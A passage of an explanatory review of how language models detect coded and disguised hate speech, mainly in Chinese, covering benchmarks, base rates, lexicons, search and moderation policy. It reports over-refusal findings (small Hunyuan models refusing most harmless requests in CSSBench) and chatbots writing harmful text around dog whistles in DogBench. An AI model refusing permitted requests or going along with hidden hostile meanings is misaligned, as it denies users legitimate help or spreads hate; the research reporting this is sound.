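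Even a whole post may also lack the context needed to judge it. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined tweets that detectors ranked as very hateful but annotators had labelled neutral. Many were replies, such as "illegal migrants, they say it themselves", that might have been hateful depending on what they answered. Images and video can matter just as much. *You Really Didn't Get That?* (2026), a benchmark of indirect and playful Chinese comments, includes screenshots but not video, although a gesture or a piece of music in a video may reveal the joke.

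### What models may have read before the test

A model can learn a term from forum posts, as people do, without undermining the test. But if it has read the page that supplied the official answer, its score is a poor guide to how it would handle terms that no such page explains.

This could easily have happened with CIBuzzBench, because its main sources are public encyclopedias of slang. One of them, Gengbaike, also supplied the entries in CHIME, which Gengbaike's users wrote between August 2020 and September 2024. Anyone collecting web pages to train a model could have copied those entries long before 2026. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) found that huge text collections do contain benchmark questions taken from the internet, mostly with the answers. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* found many pornography and gambling terms in GPT-4o's vocabulary, so the model's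 training data evidently included poorly filtered Chinese web pages.

None of this shows that a particular model read a particular entry. *You Really Didn't Get That?* comes closest to checking. Its researchers searched Dolma, an open collection of training text, for all 3,200 of their comments and concluded that word-for-word memorisation alone was unlikely to explain the scores. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out exposure. The check is also limited because Dolma is mainly English and the comments are Chinese.

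Some indirect evidence counts against large-scale memorisation. Encyclopedia entries often give the origin of an expression as well as its meaning, so a model that had memorised them should know both. When Xie and colleagues tested models from 2024, raters fully accepted 74% of DeepSeek-V3's explanations of meaning but only 35% of its accounts of origin. For GPT-4o, the figures were 54% and 19%. The models had probably learned most of the meanings from how people used the expressions, though they may also have remembered the gist of an entry and forgotten the rest.

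The exact-match scores on STATE ToxiCN also suggest that the models had not memorised the answers. A model that had memorised them would have reproduced the annotators' phrases character for character, yet GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both had an F1 below 10 for the full task. The models tested on CIBuzzBench can't have memorised its finished labels either, because Wang and colleagues published the labels only after the tests.

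Familiarity with a term seems to help. Huang and colleagues found that models scored roughly 22% to 31% lower when defining buzzwords they had not encountered before. New terms may also be harder for other reasons, so lack of exposure may not explain the whole drop.

Researchers can inflate a model's score by using the test set to choose its training settings. Bai and colleagues trained several models at different learning rates, which control how strongly each training step changes a model, and kept the rate that gave the highest F1 on the test set. This makes the scores of their trained models somewhat too high, but doesn't affect the scores of the models they only prompted.

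### How rare hateful posts are

In this invented example, a detector catches 60% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The table shows its results on three sets of 10,000 posts, each with a different share of hateful posts. The middle row uses the share of harmful terms in CIBuzzBench.

| Hateful share | Hateful posts caught | Harmless posts flagged | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
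|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,000 of 5,000 | 250 of 5,000 | 92% | 73% | 78% |
| 14.2% | 852 of 1,420 | 429 of 8,580 | 67% | 63% | 90% |
| 1% | 60 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 11% | 18% | 95% |

The detector is equally good at telling the two kinds of post apart in every row. Precision falls because there are more harmless posts to flag by mistake and fewer hateful ones to catch. Accuracy rises because the detector correctly leaves most harmless posts unflagged. When 1% of posts are hateful, the detector would have to flag only about 0.6% of harmless posts, instead of 5%, for half of its flags to be right.

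A small, balanced test can't measure a low false-alarm rate well. GPT-4o flagged 6 of the 250 harmless RedNote comments that Guo and colleagues collected, or 2.4%, and its precision was 95%. If only 1% of comments were hateful, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 16%. Precision in real use would probably be higher than that, because all the harmless comments in the test contain altered words, and ordinary comments should cause fewer false alarms.

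A hateful share of 1% is realistic for some platforms. Tonneau and colleagues randomly sampled 240,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. On average, 0.7% were hateful. *NaijaHate* (2024) found that only 0.16% of Nigerian tweets were hateful, compared with 31% in English research datasets. At 0.16%, only about 2% of the tweets flagged by the invented detector would be hateful. Neither study included Chinese.

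Tonneau and colleagues scored detectors by average precision, which summarises precision over every possible threshold for flagging a post. It was 87% on HateCheck, 40% on older research datasets and 9% on the random tweets. Much of this drop occurs because a far smaller share of the tweets are hateful. A detector that ranked posts at random would score at least 61% on the English version of HateCheck, where most sentences are hateful, but only 0.7% on the tweets.

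The tweets also posed difficulties that the other tests did not. Offensive tweets were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the language or country, and detectors often confused the two. Among the 50 tweets that the best detector for each sample ranked as most hateful, about a third were offensive but not hateful. The detectors were small or specialised systems from 2024 or earlier, so the 9% is not an estimate for current models. A better model would still lose precision as hate became rarer, unless it almost never flagged harmless posts.

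Balancing a test helps researchers measure recall when hate is rare. *ToxiFrench* (2025) uses a test set of 1,388 French messages, half of them toxic, although less than 5% of the collection they come from is toxic. A random sample of the same size would contain fewer than 70 toxic messages, too few to measure recall well. Researchers can measure recall on a balanced set and false positives on a large random sample, then calculate precision for the share of hate expected on a given platform.

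### A test built from a platform's records

*Chinese Harm-Bench* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, June 2025) was built differently at almost every step. The researchers obtained records of rule violations from one of China's largest social platforms, which they don't name. The benchmark has 1,000 items in each of six classes: gambling, pornography, abuse, fraud, illicit advertising and no violation. Hate speech has no separate score because it belongs to the abuse class, along with personal insults and harassment.

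| | STATE ToxiCN | CIBuzzBench | Chinese Harm-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful items | Forum posts | Slang terms | Messages from a platform's records |
| Harmless items | Posts from the same forums | Terms from the same sources | Answers from a chatbot training set |
| Labelling | At least two annotators per post | GPT-5.5 drafts, people check | One annotator per class checks existing labels |
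| Kappa for harm | 0.68 | 0.69 | Not reported |
| Harmful share | 62% | 14% | 83% |

Real records are a major strength because they contain the language and disguises people actually used. But the platform could only record violations it noticed, so the most successful coded hate, which neither its filters nor its users recognised, is probably missing.

The test's harmless items come from Alpaca-Chinese, a collection of answers used to train chatbots, rather than from the platform, so a model may be able to recognise them by their style alone. The test also lacks harmless jokes, quotations and playful spellings from ordinary users. This leaves little evidence about how often a model would wrongly flag a real post.

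The labels are hard to assess. Three annotators took two classes each and checked whether the platform's label fitted each item. They discarded items that didn't fit instead of moving them to another class, which probably removed many borderline cases. The annotators had first practised on shared samples until they agreed well enough, but Liu and colleagues couldn't measure agreement on the finished benchmark because only one person checked each class.

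During this work, the annotators also wrote rules for what counts as a violation. When no rule covered a valid item, they changed a rule or added one. Liu and colleagues then tested eight large models with and without these rules in the prompt. With the rules, the average macro F1 rose from 64 to 72. The average F1 for gambling rose from 69 to 85, but for abuse it stayed at about 78.

The rules may help less on new posts, because the annotators had fitted them to the same pool of items that supplied the test. Even with that advantage, the rules hardly helped with detecting abuse. A list can name the typical signs of a gambling advertisement, but whether a remark is abusive depends more on its tone and target.

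## Do models fail because they lack the meaning or because they misjudge it?

Models miss some coded hate because they don't know what a term means, and they mislabel other posts even though they know the meaning. In the most direct test so far, on a small model from 2024, not knowing the meaning explained only about a quarter of the misses. That share may differ for current models, which know more terms.

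### What each explanation predicts

If a model fails because it does not know what a term means, telling it the meaning should correct its answer. The model should also do worse on terms that appeared after its training, and its explanations of the terms it misses should be wrong.

If the model's judgement is at fault, it may explain a term correctly and still choose the wrong label, as GPT-5.5 did with "4000+". Supplying the meaning should then help little, but a new definition of hate speech or a few labelled examples could change its answers, even though neither explains the term. Judgement here includes deciding whether the writer intends the hostile sense, whether the post attacks a group or only reports an attack, and how hostile a post must be before the model flags it.

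A rise in detection counts as a repair only if the model doesn't also flag many more harmless posts.

### Teaching a model a lexicon

Bai and colleagues tried to supply missing meanings by training Qwen2.5 7B in two stages.

1. The model trains on their lexicon of 830 coded hate terms. Each entry gives the term, the groups it usually attacks, and an explanation of its literal and hostile meanings.
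2. The model trains on labelled posts from the dataset that will supply the test.

The researchers tested the model on COLD, a set of offensive and harmless posts, and on CDial-Bias, which covers social bias in dialogues. They avoided their own dataset, STATE ToxiCN, because the lexicon came from the same work as the dataset and could have given away some of the answers.

The column for harmless posts in this table follows from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

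| Training | COLD recall | COLD precision | Harmless COLD posts flagged | COLD F1 | CDial-Bias F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 80% | 12% | 62.1 | 44.6 |
| Lexicon only | 88% | 60% | 54% | 71.2 | 41.7 |
| Labelled posts only | 57% | 86% | 8% | 68.7 | 58.3 |
| Lexicon, then labelled posts | 60% | 86% | 9% | 70.6 | 60.0 |

Adding the lexicon to the usual training raised F1 by 1.9 points on COLD and 1.8 on CDial-Bias. On COLD, the model caught slightly more offensive posts while wrongly flagging almost no additional harmless ones, as we would expect if models fail because they lack the meaning. But the gain is small, and without repeated runs it is hard to rule out chance.

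The lexicon alone had a much larger effect. It gave the highest F1 on COLD, but the model flagged more than half of the harmless posts and its accuracy fell from 70% to 66%. Every term in the lexicon is hateful, so the model probably learned to call posts offensive more readily. Training on HED-COLD's disguised sentences had also taught the model more than how to decode them.

If the meanings themselves helped, the gain from the two-stage training should be concentrated in posts that contain a term from the lexicon. Bai and colleagues don't report results for those posts separately.

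*Explain the Flag* (2026) combines language models with vocabularies of offensive terms and their meanings in Greek, English and French. The combined system did better than language models alone, but it tended to flag borderline expressions as hate speech.

### Looking up new terms

A model can also look up a term when needed. Cui and colleagues trained models to do this with a method called SeTox.

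1. The model reads a sentence and picks out any term that it can't interpret or that seems to have an unusual meaning.
2. It searches for the term on Google and reads the results.
3. It applies what it has found to the sentence, then gives a label and an explanation.

If nothing in the sentence needs looking up, the model judges it directly. The training set had 1,595 sentences, about half of them harmless. For sentences with new terms, the researchers supplied search results and an explanation based on those results, so the model could learn to use such evidence.

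They also checked which terms the original model, Qwen2.5 7B, already knew by asking it to explain each one. People then judged whether the explanation captured the term's new meaning. The table shows the share of toxic sentences that each version of the model detected.

| Version of Qwen2.5 7B | Terms it could explain | Terms it couldn't explain |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71% | 52% |
| Trained without search | 91% | 85% |
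| Trained with search | 92% | 94% |

Qwen2.5 7B did 19 points worse on terms it couldn't explain. Most of that gap seems to come from what this model in particular didn't know, rather than from the terms being harder for any model, because other models did about equally well on both groups. GPT-4o caught 57% of the sentences in the first group and 55% in the second, and Gemini 3 Flash caught 92% in both.

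The gap disappeared with search. The trained model wrongly flagged only about two of the 134 harmless sentences, so it wasn't just flagging everything. This is the best evidence that supplying a meaning can correct a model's answer.

But most of the improvement came from training alone. On the terms the original model couldn't explain, training raised detection by 33 points and search added another 9. The model can't have learned many of the tested meanings in training, because the training and test sets seem to use different terms. The training set has 484 toxic sentences with new terms and the test set has 490, which add up to 974, exactly the number of terms in the lexicon.

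The model trained without search often gave the right label for the wrong reason. One sentence used 深井冰 (shēnjǐngbīng), "ice deep underground", which sounds like 神经病 (shénjīngbìng), "mentally ill". The model correctly called the sentence toxic but explained the term as mocking someone for being emotionally detached.

The trained model may also have learned to recognise how the test sentences were written, because Qwen3-Max wrote the toxic sentences for both training and testing. The "ice deep underground" sentence opens with the same words as an example in Qwen3-Max's instructions. The version without search may also have flagged more harmless sentences, but Cui and colleagues don't report its false positives.

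### How quickly terms go out of date

Qwen2.5 7B has a knowledge cutoff of October 2023. In February 2024, China's televised Spring Festival Gala gave rise to the term 春山学 (chūnshānxué), "spring mountain philosophy", which mocks people who scheme at the expense of the group. The original model gave a made-up meaning for the term and misjudged the sentence containing it, while the version with search found the correct meaning. A lexicon completed a month before the broadcast would not have included the term either.

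Ordinary words with new meanings are harder to track than new phrases. A lexicon can add "spring mountain philosophy" as a new entry, but "Android" was already a common word before people used it as an insult. Its harmless meaning is still in use, so the lexicon has to record both.

Terms from films, television and livestreams were the hardest for Qwen2.5 7B, and terms from folk culture were the easiest. Cui and colleagues attribute this to age, since folk expressions have had longer to enter the training data. The evidence is indirect because they compared terms by origin, not date. To measure how quickly a lexicon becomes less useful, researchers would have to test the same lexicon on new posts every few months.

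Search results can also be out of date. Cui and colleagues counted a term as toxic only if the first page of Google results showed a harmful meaning, so their test covers terms that the web already explains. A search for a dog whistle that a small group invented last week may return only its innocent meaning.

The model must also look up the right term. Its search phrase included the toxic term in 91% of cases and matched it exactly in 75%. In one failure, it cut a swear word in half and searched for a meaningless fragment.

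Even when a search finds the meaning of a coded term, the model can still mislabel the sentence. In one case, the model recognised "little fairy" as derogatory but called the sentence safe because it also mentioned acting cute. In another, it worked out that "calcium tablets" meant "gay films" and saw nothing unsafe in the sentence. The researchers counted this as an error because distributing such films is illegal, so the second case is a disagreement about the rules.

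### Ten examples and a lower threshold

Yang and colleagues showed how much a model's answers can change even when its understanding doesn't improve. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini (trained it further) on 10, 20 or 40 examples from their benchmark of disguised toxic posts. They also prompted the original model to look for signs of hidden abuse and restore the disguised words before judging the post.

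| Version of GPT-4o-mini | Split characters caught | Pinyin initials caught | Emoji caught | Ordinary harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, standard prompt | 59% | 51% | 73% | 3% |
| Fine-tuned on 10 examples | 98% | 99% | 95% | 31% |
| Fine-tuned on 40 examples | 99% | 99% | 97% | 31% |
| Original, restore-first prompt | 97% | 94% | 94% | 3% |

With ten examples, the model caught nearly every disguised post, but false positives rose more than tenfold. The harmless posts had no added disguises, so the model had become more likely to call any post toxic, not just those with odd spelling. It flagged one harmless post whose writer used emoji to admire someone for running five kilometres a day and joked that their own leg would break.

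If the test had contained equal numbers of ordinary harmless posts and toxic posts with split characters, accuracy would still have risen, from 78% to 84%.

Native Chinese speakers found that the fine-tuned model had misread 74% of the split characters, 63% of the pinyin initials and 43% of the emoji. Yang and colleagues don't give misreading rates for the original model, so we can't tell how much, if at all, fine-tuning changed its understanding. But the fine-tuned model flagged 98% of the posts with split characters while misreading most of those characters, so it was not relying on their meaning.

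The restore-first prompt worked much better. It raised detection almost as much as fine-tuning, with hardly any extra false positives. Misreadings fell to 48%, 39% and 13%, all lower than after fine-tuning. Judging by the percentages, the checkers probably looked at only about 20 to 30 posts for each kind of disguise, so the exact rates are uncertain.

This result shows that a model can know a word and fail to use that knowledge, and neither explanation fully covers this. A prompt with a few examples can't teach a model hundreds of toxic words, so GPT-4o-mini must already have known many of them, but it needed an instruction to decode the text before judging it. Researchers who try only one prompt could mistake this failure for not knowing the word.

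### Swearing as a shortcut

Coded hate often contains no swear words, so a model that relies on swearing as a sign of hate will tend to miss it, even if it knows what the terms mean. Ye, Song and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Profanity as a cue* by separating hatefulness from profanity. For example, "The fucking train is late again" is profane but harmless.

The table shows accuracy on REACT, a set of posts in Russian, Ukrainian and Afrikaans, when the prompt had no examples. The last row shows how often two human annotators agreed.

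| Model | Hateful, no profanity | Hateful, profane | Harmless, no profanity | Harmless, profane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 81% | 98% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 64% | 80% | 98% | 88% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 90% | 97% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77% | 96% | 97% | 83% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 58% | 80% | 97% | 77% |
| Human agreement | 92% | 95% | 96% | 86% |

All five models were 16 to 24 points less accurate on hateful posts without profanity than on those with it. Human agreement differed by only 3 points between the two groups. However, the groups contain different posts, so those without profanity may also be subtler in other ways.

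A second experiment avoids this problem by comparing answers to the same sentences before and after a change. Ye and colleagues added a general swear word, not directed at anyone, to the end of harmless English sentences from HateCheck. Accuracy fell sharply across the models, and larger models tended to lose more accuracy. The swear word gave the models no new reason to think that the writer hated a group, so the drop is strong evidence of faulty judgement.

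Adding a swear word to hateful sentences made little difference, which suggests that the models can recognise openly hateful sentences without profanity. When the researchers masked the profanity in hateful sentences, the models missed more of them. That result is harder to interpret because the masked word was sometimes a slur, so masking it also removed some of the hate.

On REACT, adding examples to the prompt raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy on hateful posts without profanity from 64% to 85%, but lowered it on harmless profane posts from 88% to 72%. Asking models to reason first had mixed effects. The reasoning prompt told them to begin by checking for profanity, which may have encouraged them to rely on it when judging whether a post was hateful.

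The study included no Chinese text and tested only small open models and Google's Perspective tool. It shows a weakness that could make models miss coded hate in Chinese, but not how often this happens.

Other evidence suggests that a model's judgement can change without new vocabulary. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) found that models recognised implicit hate in HateCheck better when the definition mentioned coded language, irony and sarcasm. The effect was strongest for a Mistral model.

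### How much each explanation accounts for

The results from Cui and colleagues allow a rough estimate for Qwen2.5 7B. Its overall recall is a weighted average:

recall = k × recall on known terms + (1 − k) × recall on unknown terms

Here k is the share of toxic sentences whose term the model could explain, about 52%. The model caught 71% of those sentences and 52% of the rest, so the formula gives an overall recall of 0.52 × 71% + 0.48 × 52%, or 62%. If the model had known every term and caught 71% of all toxic sentences, its recall would have risen by 9 percentage points, which is about a quarter of the 38 points it missed. If it had learned no new terms but caught every toxic sentence whose term it could already explain, its recall would have risen to 77%.

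Faulty judgement was therefore the larger problem on this test. The estimate depends on the mix of terms, and missing knowledge would cause more of the failures on a test of very recent slang. A model that can explain a term when asked may also still fail to recall its meaning when reading it in a sentence.

Not knowing the meaning matters most when the term is new, the model is small, or the model can't decode the disguise. Misjudging the meaning matters more for established terms, especially those with a common harmless use. Wang and colleagues' results hint that even the strongest models can understand a term and still misjudge its harm. When the prompt included two examples, human graders rated GPT-5.5's explanations much higher, but its harm labels hardly improved.

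A model may also contain useful information that its answer doesn't reflect. Wei and colleagues trained a classifier on Baichuan2 13B's internal numbers, and it reached an F1 of 74 on ToxiCN, far above the score of the model's own answers. Training the classifier didn't change what Baichuan2 had learned, but the classifier itself learned from about 9,000 labelled posts, so part of the gain may come from learning which words and topics the annotators tended to label as hateful.

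### An experiment that would separate them

Researchers could test both explanations with real posts that use the same terms in hateful and harmless ways. They would first ask the model to explain each term in a separate conversation, so that the explanation couldn't influence the label. They would then ask it to label every post under four conditions:

1. the post alone;
2. the post with a note of similar length about an unrelated word;
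3. the post with a note giving both the hostile and the harmless meanings of the coded term;
4. the post with the same note about the coded term and a written rule for what counts as hate speech.

The unrelated note is a control, because any note might make a model flag more posts. The note about the coded term has to include both meanings, or it would give away the answer. This invented example shows how three models might respond. Each cell gives the number of hateful posts flagged, then the number of harmless posts flagged, each out of 100.

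| Main problem | Post alone | Unrelated note | Both meanings | Both meanings and a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing meaning | 55, 5 | 55, 5 | 90, 5 | 91, 5 |
| Faulty judgement | 55, 5 | 56, 5 | 58, 5 | 88, 6 |
| Easily made suspicious | 55, 5 | 82, 31 | 84, 32 | 85, 30 |

The first model improves when given the meanings of the coded terms, and the second improves only when also given a rule. The third flags more text, hateful or not, when given any note. GPT-4o-mini did much the same after fine-tuning on ten examples.

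For altered spellings, a fifth condition could replace the disguised word with the original, as C²TU is designed to do automatically. If the model still gave the wrong label, the disguise couldn't be the only problem. Native speakers should label the posts under the same conditions, because some of the model's answers may no longer count as errors once people see the rule and change their labels.

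The test would need several hundred posts of each kind. With 400 hateful posts, a recall of about 50% would be uncertain by roughly 5 percentage points either way, which is precise enough to detect differences as large as those in the example. The test should also include terms that appeared after the model's training ended, since the model may have learned older terms from the same web pages that the researchers used to write the notes.

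## What does a score say about safety?

A good recognition score is evidence that a model knows some coded terms. It is much weaker evidence that the model would moderate a platform well or reply safely to its own users. These are three separate claims, and each needs its own test:

- The model understands the term. Asking for an explanation tests this most directly.
- The model would moderate posts well, flagging the hateful ones and leaving the harmless ones alone. Testing this takes whole posts of both kinds.
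- The model would itself respond safely when a user brings up the term. Testing this takes the model's own replies.

Understanding coded language, detecting harmful posts and avoiding harmful replies are different tasks, and a model can do one without another. GPT-5.5 understood "4000+" but labelled it non-harmful. After training on ten examples, GPT-4o-mini caught nearly all the posts with split characters but misread most of the characters. A chatbot could also avoid harmful replies by refusing to discuss any unfamiliar phrase.

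### Replies to dog whistles

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Hear the Dogwhistle?*, tested replies in English. To build their benchmark, DogBench, they inserted 223 dog whistles from the glossary by Mendelsohn and colleagues into 50 prompt templates, which gave 11,150 prompts. For comparison, they made another 5,900 prompts with 118 openly offensive terms. The prompts asked for role-play, opinions, humour or stories, and some told the model to support or oppose whatever the term stood for.

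Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged replies from ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, 16.7% of the replies to dog whistles were harmful, compared with 3.8% of the replies to offensive terms. All ten models did worse with dog whistles, and their rates of harmful replies to them ranged from 12% for Microsoft's Phi-4 to 25% for Mixtral 8x7B.

| Kind of request | Harmful replies, dog whistles | Harmful replies, offensive terms | Ratio |
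|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 21.5% | 9.6% | 2.2 |
| Role-play | 17.8% | 2.4% | 7.5 |
| Story | 14.7% | 2.0% | 7.5 |
| Opinion | 11.8% | 0.9% | 13 |

Liu and colleagues argue that safety training concentrates on open abuse, so a chatbot refuses or answers carefully when a prompt contains a slur but not when it contains a dog whistle. This is plausible, and if they are right, a developer who tests a chatbot only with slurs will overestimate its safety.

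### How much of the gap comes from the scoring

The judge applied different rules to the two kinds of term. For a dog whistle, it received the hidden meaning and counted a reply as harmful if, given that meaning, the reply defended or normalised hostile attitudes. For an offensive term, it received no meaning, and its instructions described the task as detecting explicit harm. Those instructions also mentioned replies that normalise harmful attitudes, so some subtle harm could count for both kinds of term, but the instructions for dog whistles put much more emphasis on it.

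For Llama 3.1 8B, 16.8% of replies to dog whistles were harmful, compared with 5.8% of replies to offensive terms. Only 0.33% of the replies to dog whistles were explicitly harmful, so the model's higher rate for dog whistles depends entirely on replies that are harmful only in light of a hidden meaning. If only explicit harm counted for dog whistles, the model would look safer with them than with slurs. That comparison would unfairly favour dog whistles, because the 5.8% may include some subtle harm.

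Many of the terms are also ordinary political vocabulary, such as "public school", "property rights" and "food stamps". Most people who want a speech in favour of property rights mean the phrase literally, but the judge could count the speech as support for a hidden racist message. An argument against "multiculturalism", another term on the list, may be more hostile than one in favour. This may partly explain why 13.5% of replies were harmful even when the prompt asked the model to oppose the term.

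People checked 500 of the judge's scores and agreed with 92.6% of them. This suggests that the judge applied its rules correctly, but it can't show that the rules treated the two kinds of term equally. The figure also doesn't correct for chance agreement, which matters because most replies were harmless. People disagreed with the other 7.4% of scores, which is about twice the overall rate of harmful replies to offensive terms.

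Liu and colleagues' repeat test on Llama 3.1 8B is also weaker evidence than it looks. They switched off the randomness in the model's answers and reported a similar gap, but the four new figures for offensive terms match the main results for the larger Llama 3.1 70B to two decimal places, so someone probably copied them from the wrong row.

DogBench shows that chatbots will sometimes write persuasive or funny text around a coded term without any sign of caution. The fourfold ratio is much less certain. A fairer test would apply one set of rules to every reply. It would also include political terms with no hidden meaning, to measure how often the judge labels ordinary advocacy as harmful.

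Better understanding may also make replies more harmful. Llama 3.1 70B gave harmful replies to 19.8% of the dog-whistle prompts, compared with 16.8% for the 8B version. For Qwen2.5, the figures were 16.0% for the 72B version and 15.1% for the 32B version. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models may understand the hidden meaning more often and go along with it. Two pairs of models are weak evidence for this, and DogBench doesn't measure whether the models knew the terms.

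### Refusing too much

A model can also look safe because it refuses a great deal. *CSSBench* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Chinese on ten small models with at most 8 billion parameters, using about 900 harmful requests with disguised wording and 250 borderline but harmless requests. One harmless request asks how the sexual passages in *Jin Ping Mei*, a classic Ming dynasty novel, differ in literary value from pornography. The benchmark puts hate and fraud in the same category, so it has no separate score for hate speech.

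The table shows five of the models. The first column of figures is the average over the six categories of harmful request. The second is an estimate calculated from the published error rates that combine both kinds of mistake.

| Model | Harmful requests answered unsafely | Harmless requests refused (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 31% | 77% |
| Hunyuan-0.5B | 32% | 87% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35% | 16% |
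| Pangu-7B | 38% | 23% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39% | 49% |

Hunyuan-1.8B would rank first on a test with only harmful requests, but it apparently refused about three-quarters of the harmless requests too. Qwen3-8B would score slightly lower for safety on such a test, but it was far more useful.

The refusal figures need some caution. Zhou and colleagues define over-refusal as the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, but they also write that the judge labelled these replies safe or unsafe, which does not show whether the model refused. The judge, Qwen3Guard, comes from the same family as Qwen3-8B, so its labels may have been biased towards that model.

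Testing with plain wording made some models look safer than they were. In the fraud and hate category, Qwen3-8B answered 45% of the disguised requests unsafely, 56% more than when the same requests were in plain Chinese. The three Hunyuan models did about as well or slightly better on the disguised versions. A developer who tested only plain requests would therefore overestimate Qwen3-8B's lead over them.

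Larger models can also refuse unevenly. The Oversight Board, an independent body that makes binding decisions about individual posts on Meta's platforms, tested some of the most widely used models. It found in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) that models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI were significantly less likely to criticise restrictive political regimes. An average refusal rate would hide this pattern.

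### Missed hate and wrongly removed speech

A moderation system can fail by leaving hate speech up or by taking legitimate speech down. Reclaimed slurs test for both failures, because members of the targeted group now use them among themselves with pride or affection, while outsiders still use them as insults.

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) audited how automated systems handle three such words in English. They used 100 posts for each word, and at least five members of the community concerned had judged each post. About 59% of the uses were reclaimed. They tested four general models, such as GPT-4o, four moderation systems, and Google's older Perspective tool.

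The systems agreed very poorly with the communities' judgements, with kappas between −0.10 and 0.30. A program that called every use reclaimed would have been correct about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation beat that, and only when the prompt included definitions. Results were worst for the n-word, where nearly every system agreed with the annotators no more often than chance. A platform that relied on these systems would put Black users at particular risk of losing harmless posts.

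WildGuard, a safety model from the research institute AI2, flagged every reclaimed use. The same could happen if a platform used it for social media posts without testing it first. Its developers built it to screen requests to chatbots, so the result doesn't show that it fails at its intended job.

Omni-Moderation wrongly gave high hate or harassment scores to many reclaimed uses and near-zero hate scores to many posts that used the b-word as an insult. Raising the threshold for removal would leave up more of the reclaimed uses, but also more of the insults.

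The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the annotators had to assume that the writer belonged to the community, and the basic prompt didn't tell the models this. A fuller prompt did, and it also defined reclaimed and derogatory use. With it, F1 for reclaimed uses rose for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 and fell for Llama 3 and WildChat. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from missing information. Moderators often lack it too, because writers rarely identify themselves in a post.

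Google's ShieldGemma takes its policy as part of the prompt, so Chance and Chang could add a sentence saying that reclaimed language is allowed. With this addition, the model's F1 for reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The average probability it gave for a violation fell by 13 percentage points for reclaimed uses and by 6 points for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang conclude that the model became more lenient without getting better at telling the two apart. But the probability fell about twice as much for reclaimed uses, so the model may also have got slightly better at distinguishing them. The more lenient policy would also let more real insults through.

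The sample is small and the models are old, so the exact figures won't apply to current systems. The same difficulty exists in Chinese, where txl can be a neutral abbreviation or part of an insult, and "little fairy" can still be a compliment.

### What each mistake costs

Which model is best depends partly on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A simple way to compare two models is to add up the costs:

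total cost = missed items × cost of a miss + false positives × cost of a false positive

With English instructions on CIBuzzBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 159 harmful terms and wrongly flagged 115 harmless ones. GPT-5.5 missed 111 and wrongly flagged 298, which is 48 fewer misses but 183 more false positives. GPT-5.5's errors do less total harm only if a miss is more than 3.8 times as harmful as a false positive (183 ÷ 48).

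Which model is the better choice depends on how rare harmful items are. Suppose each model kept its recall and false positive rate, but only 1% of the items were harmful. A miss would then have to be about 63 times as bad as a false positive for GPT-5.5 to be the better choice. The test items are terms, not posts, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a ranking by F1 can't settle which model a platform should use.

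A false positive also costs much more if the system deletes the post automatically than if a person reviews it first.

### How language models are entering moderation

Platforms have used automated classifiers for about a decade, and they are now adding language models. *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (Bernard, 2025) reports Meta's January 2025 announcement that it would use them for a second opinion on some content. In August 2025, TikTok announced plans to lay off moderators in favour of AI systems. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a report from the European legal non-profit ECNL, lists automated removal, flagging, detecting patterns of behaviour and notifying users among the current uses.

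The Oversight Board took public comments on this change in 2026. In its comment, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, CyberWell, a non-profit that campaigns against online antisemitism, expects language models to review more posts, explain decisions to users better and leave human moderators more time for difficult cases. It also warns that coded language and humour can make hateful posts look harmless.

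CyberWell's example is an Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with a caption that combines "6 million" with a juice box emoji. The emoji stands for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". The emoji alone is a picture of a drink, so a system that checked nothing else would have no reason to flag it.

In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board objects to language models in effect deciding what people may post unless human rights are central to how the models work. It wants companies to explain how they align the models with human rights standards and to regularly audit the models' actual performance. A benchmark score can't replace such an audit, because the benchmark's posts are not the ones the platform removed or left up.

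In China, the pressure comes from a draft law against "cyberviolence", a term that covers cyberbullying and other online abuse. The Cyberspace Administration of China published the draft on 29 July 2026. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, *China releases draft law on anti-cyberviolence for public comment* (2026), the 60-article draft would require platforms to build databases of typical features, libraries of sample cases and early-warning models. Platforms would also have to stop cyberviolence from spreading as soon as they detected it. The most serious violations could bring fines of up to 10 million yuan for a company and 1 million yuan for the staff directly responsible.

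The draft covers discriminatory content and incitement to hatred only as part of concentrated or sustained conduct against individuals or organisations, so a single coded post about an entire ethnic group might fall outside it. The CMS summary doesn't mention language models, so a platform could presumably use simpler classifiers.

Stan (2026) adds in *China drafts cyberbullying rules that reach AI-generated abuse* that platforms would have to keep blacklists of repeat offenders and offer a one-click way to block incoming messages and comments. Blocking can protect users from coded abuse that the classifier doesn't recognise.

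The fines could encourage platforms to remove too much. A platform that misses abuse risks a penalty, but the CMS summary lists no matching penalty for removing harmless posts, so a company would have good reason to choose a model with high recall, even if many of its flags were wrong.

A platform may need to know more than the words used. Huanqiu's *抖音发布2026网暴治理新规,判定更透明、治理更精准* (2026), a news report, lists factors that Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, considers under its new rules on online abuse. They include the target, the number of people taking part, how often they post and how long the episode lasts. None of these is visible in a single term, and most are not visible in a single post.

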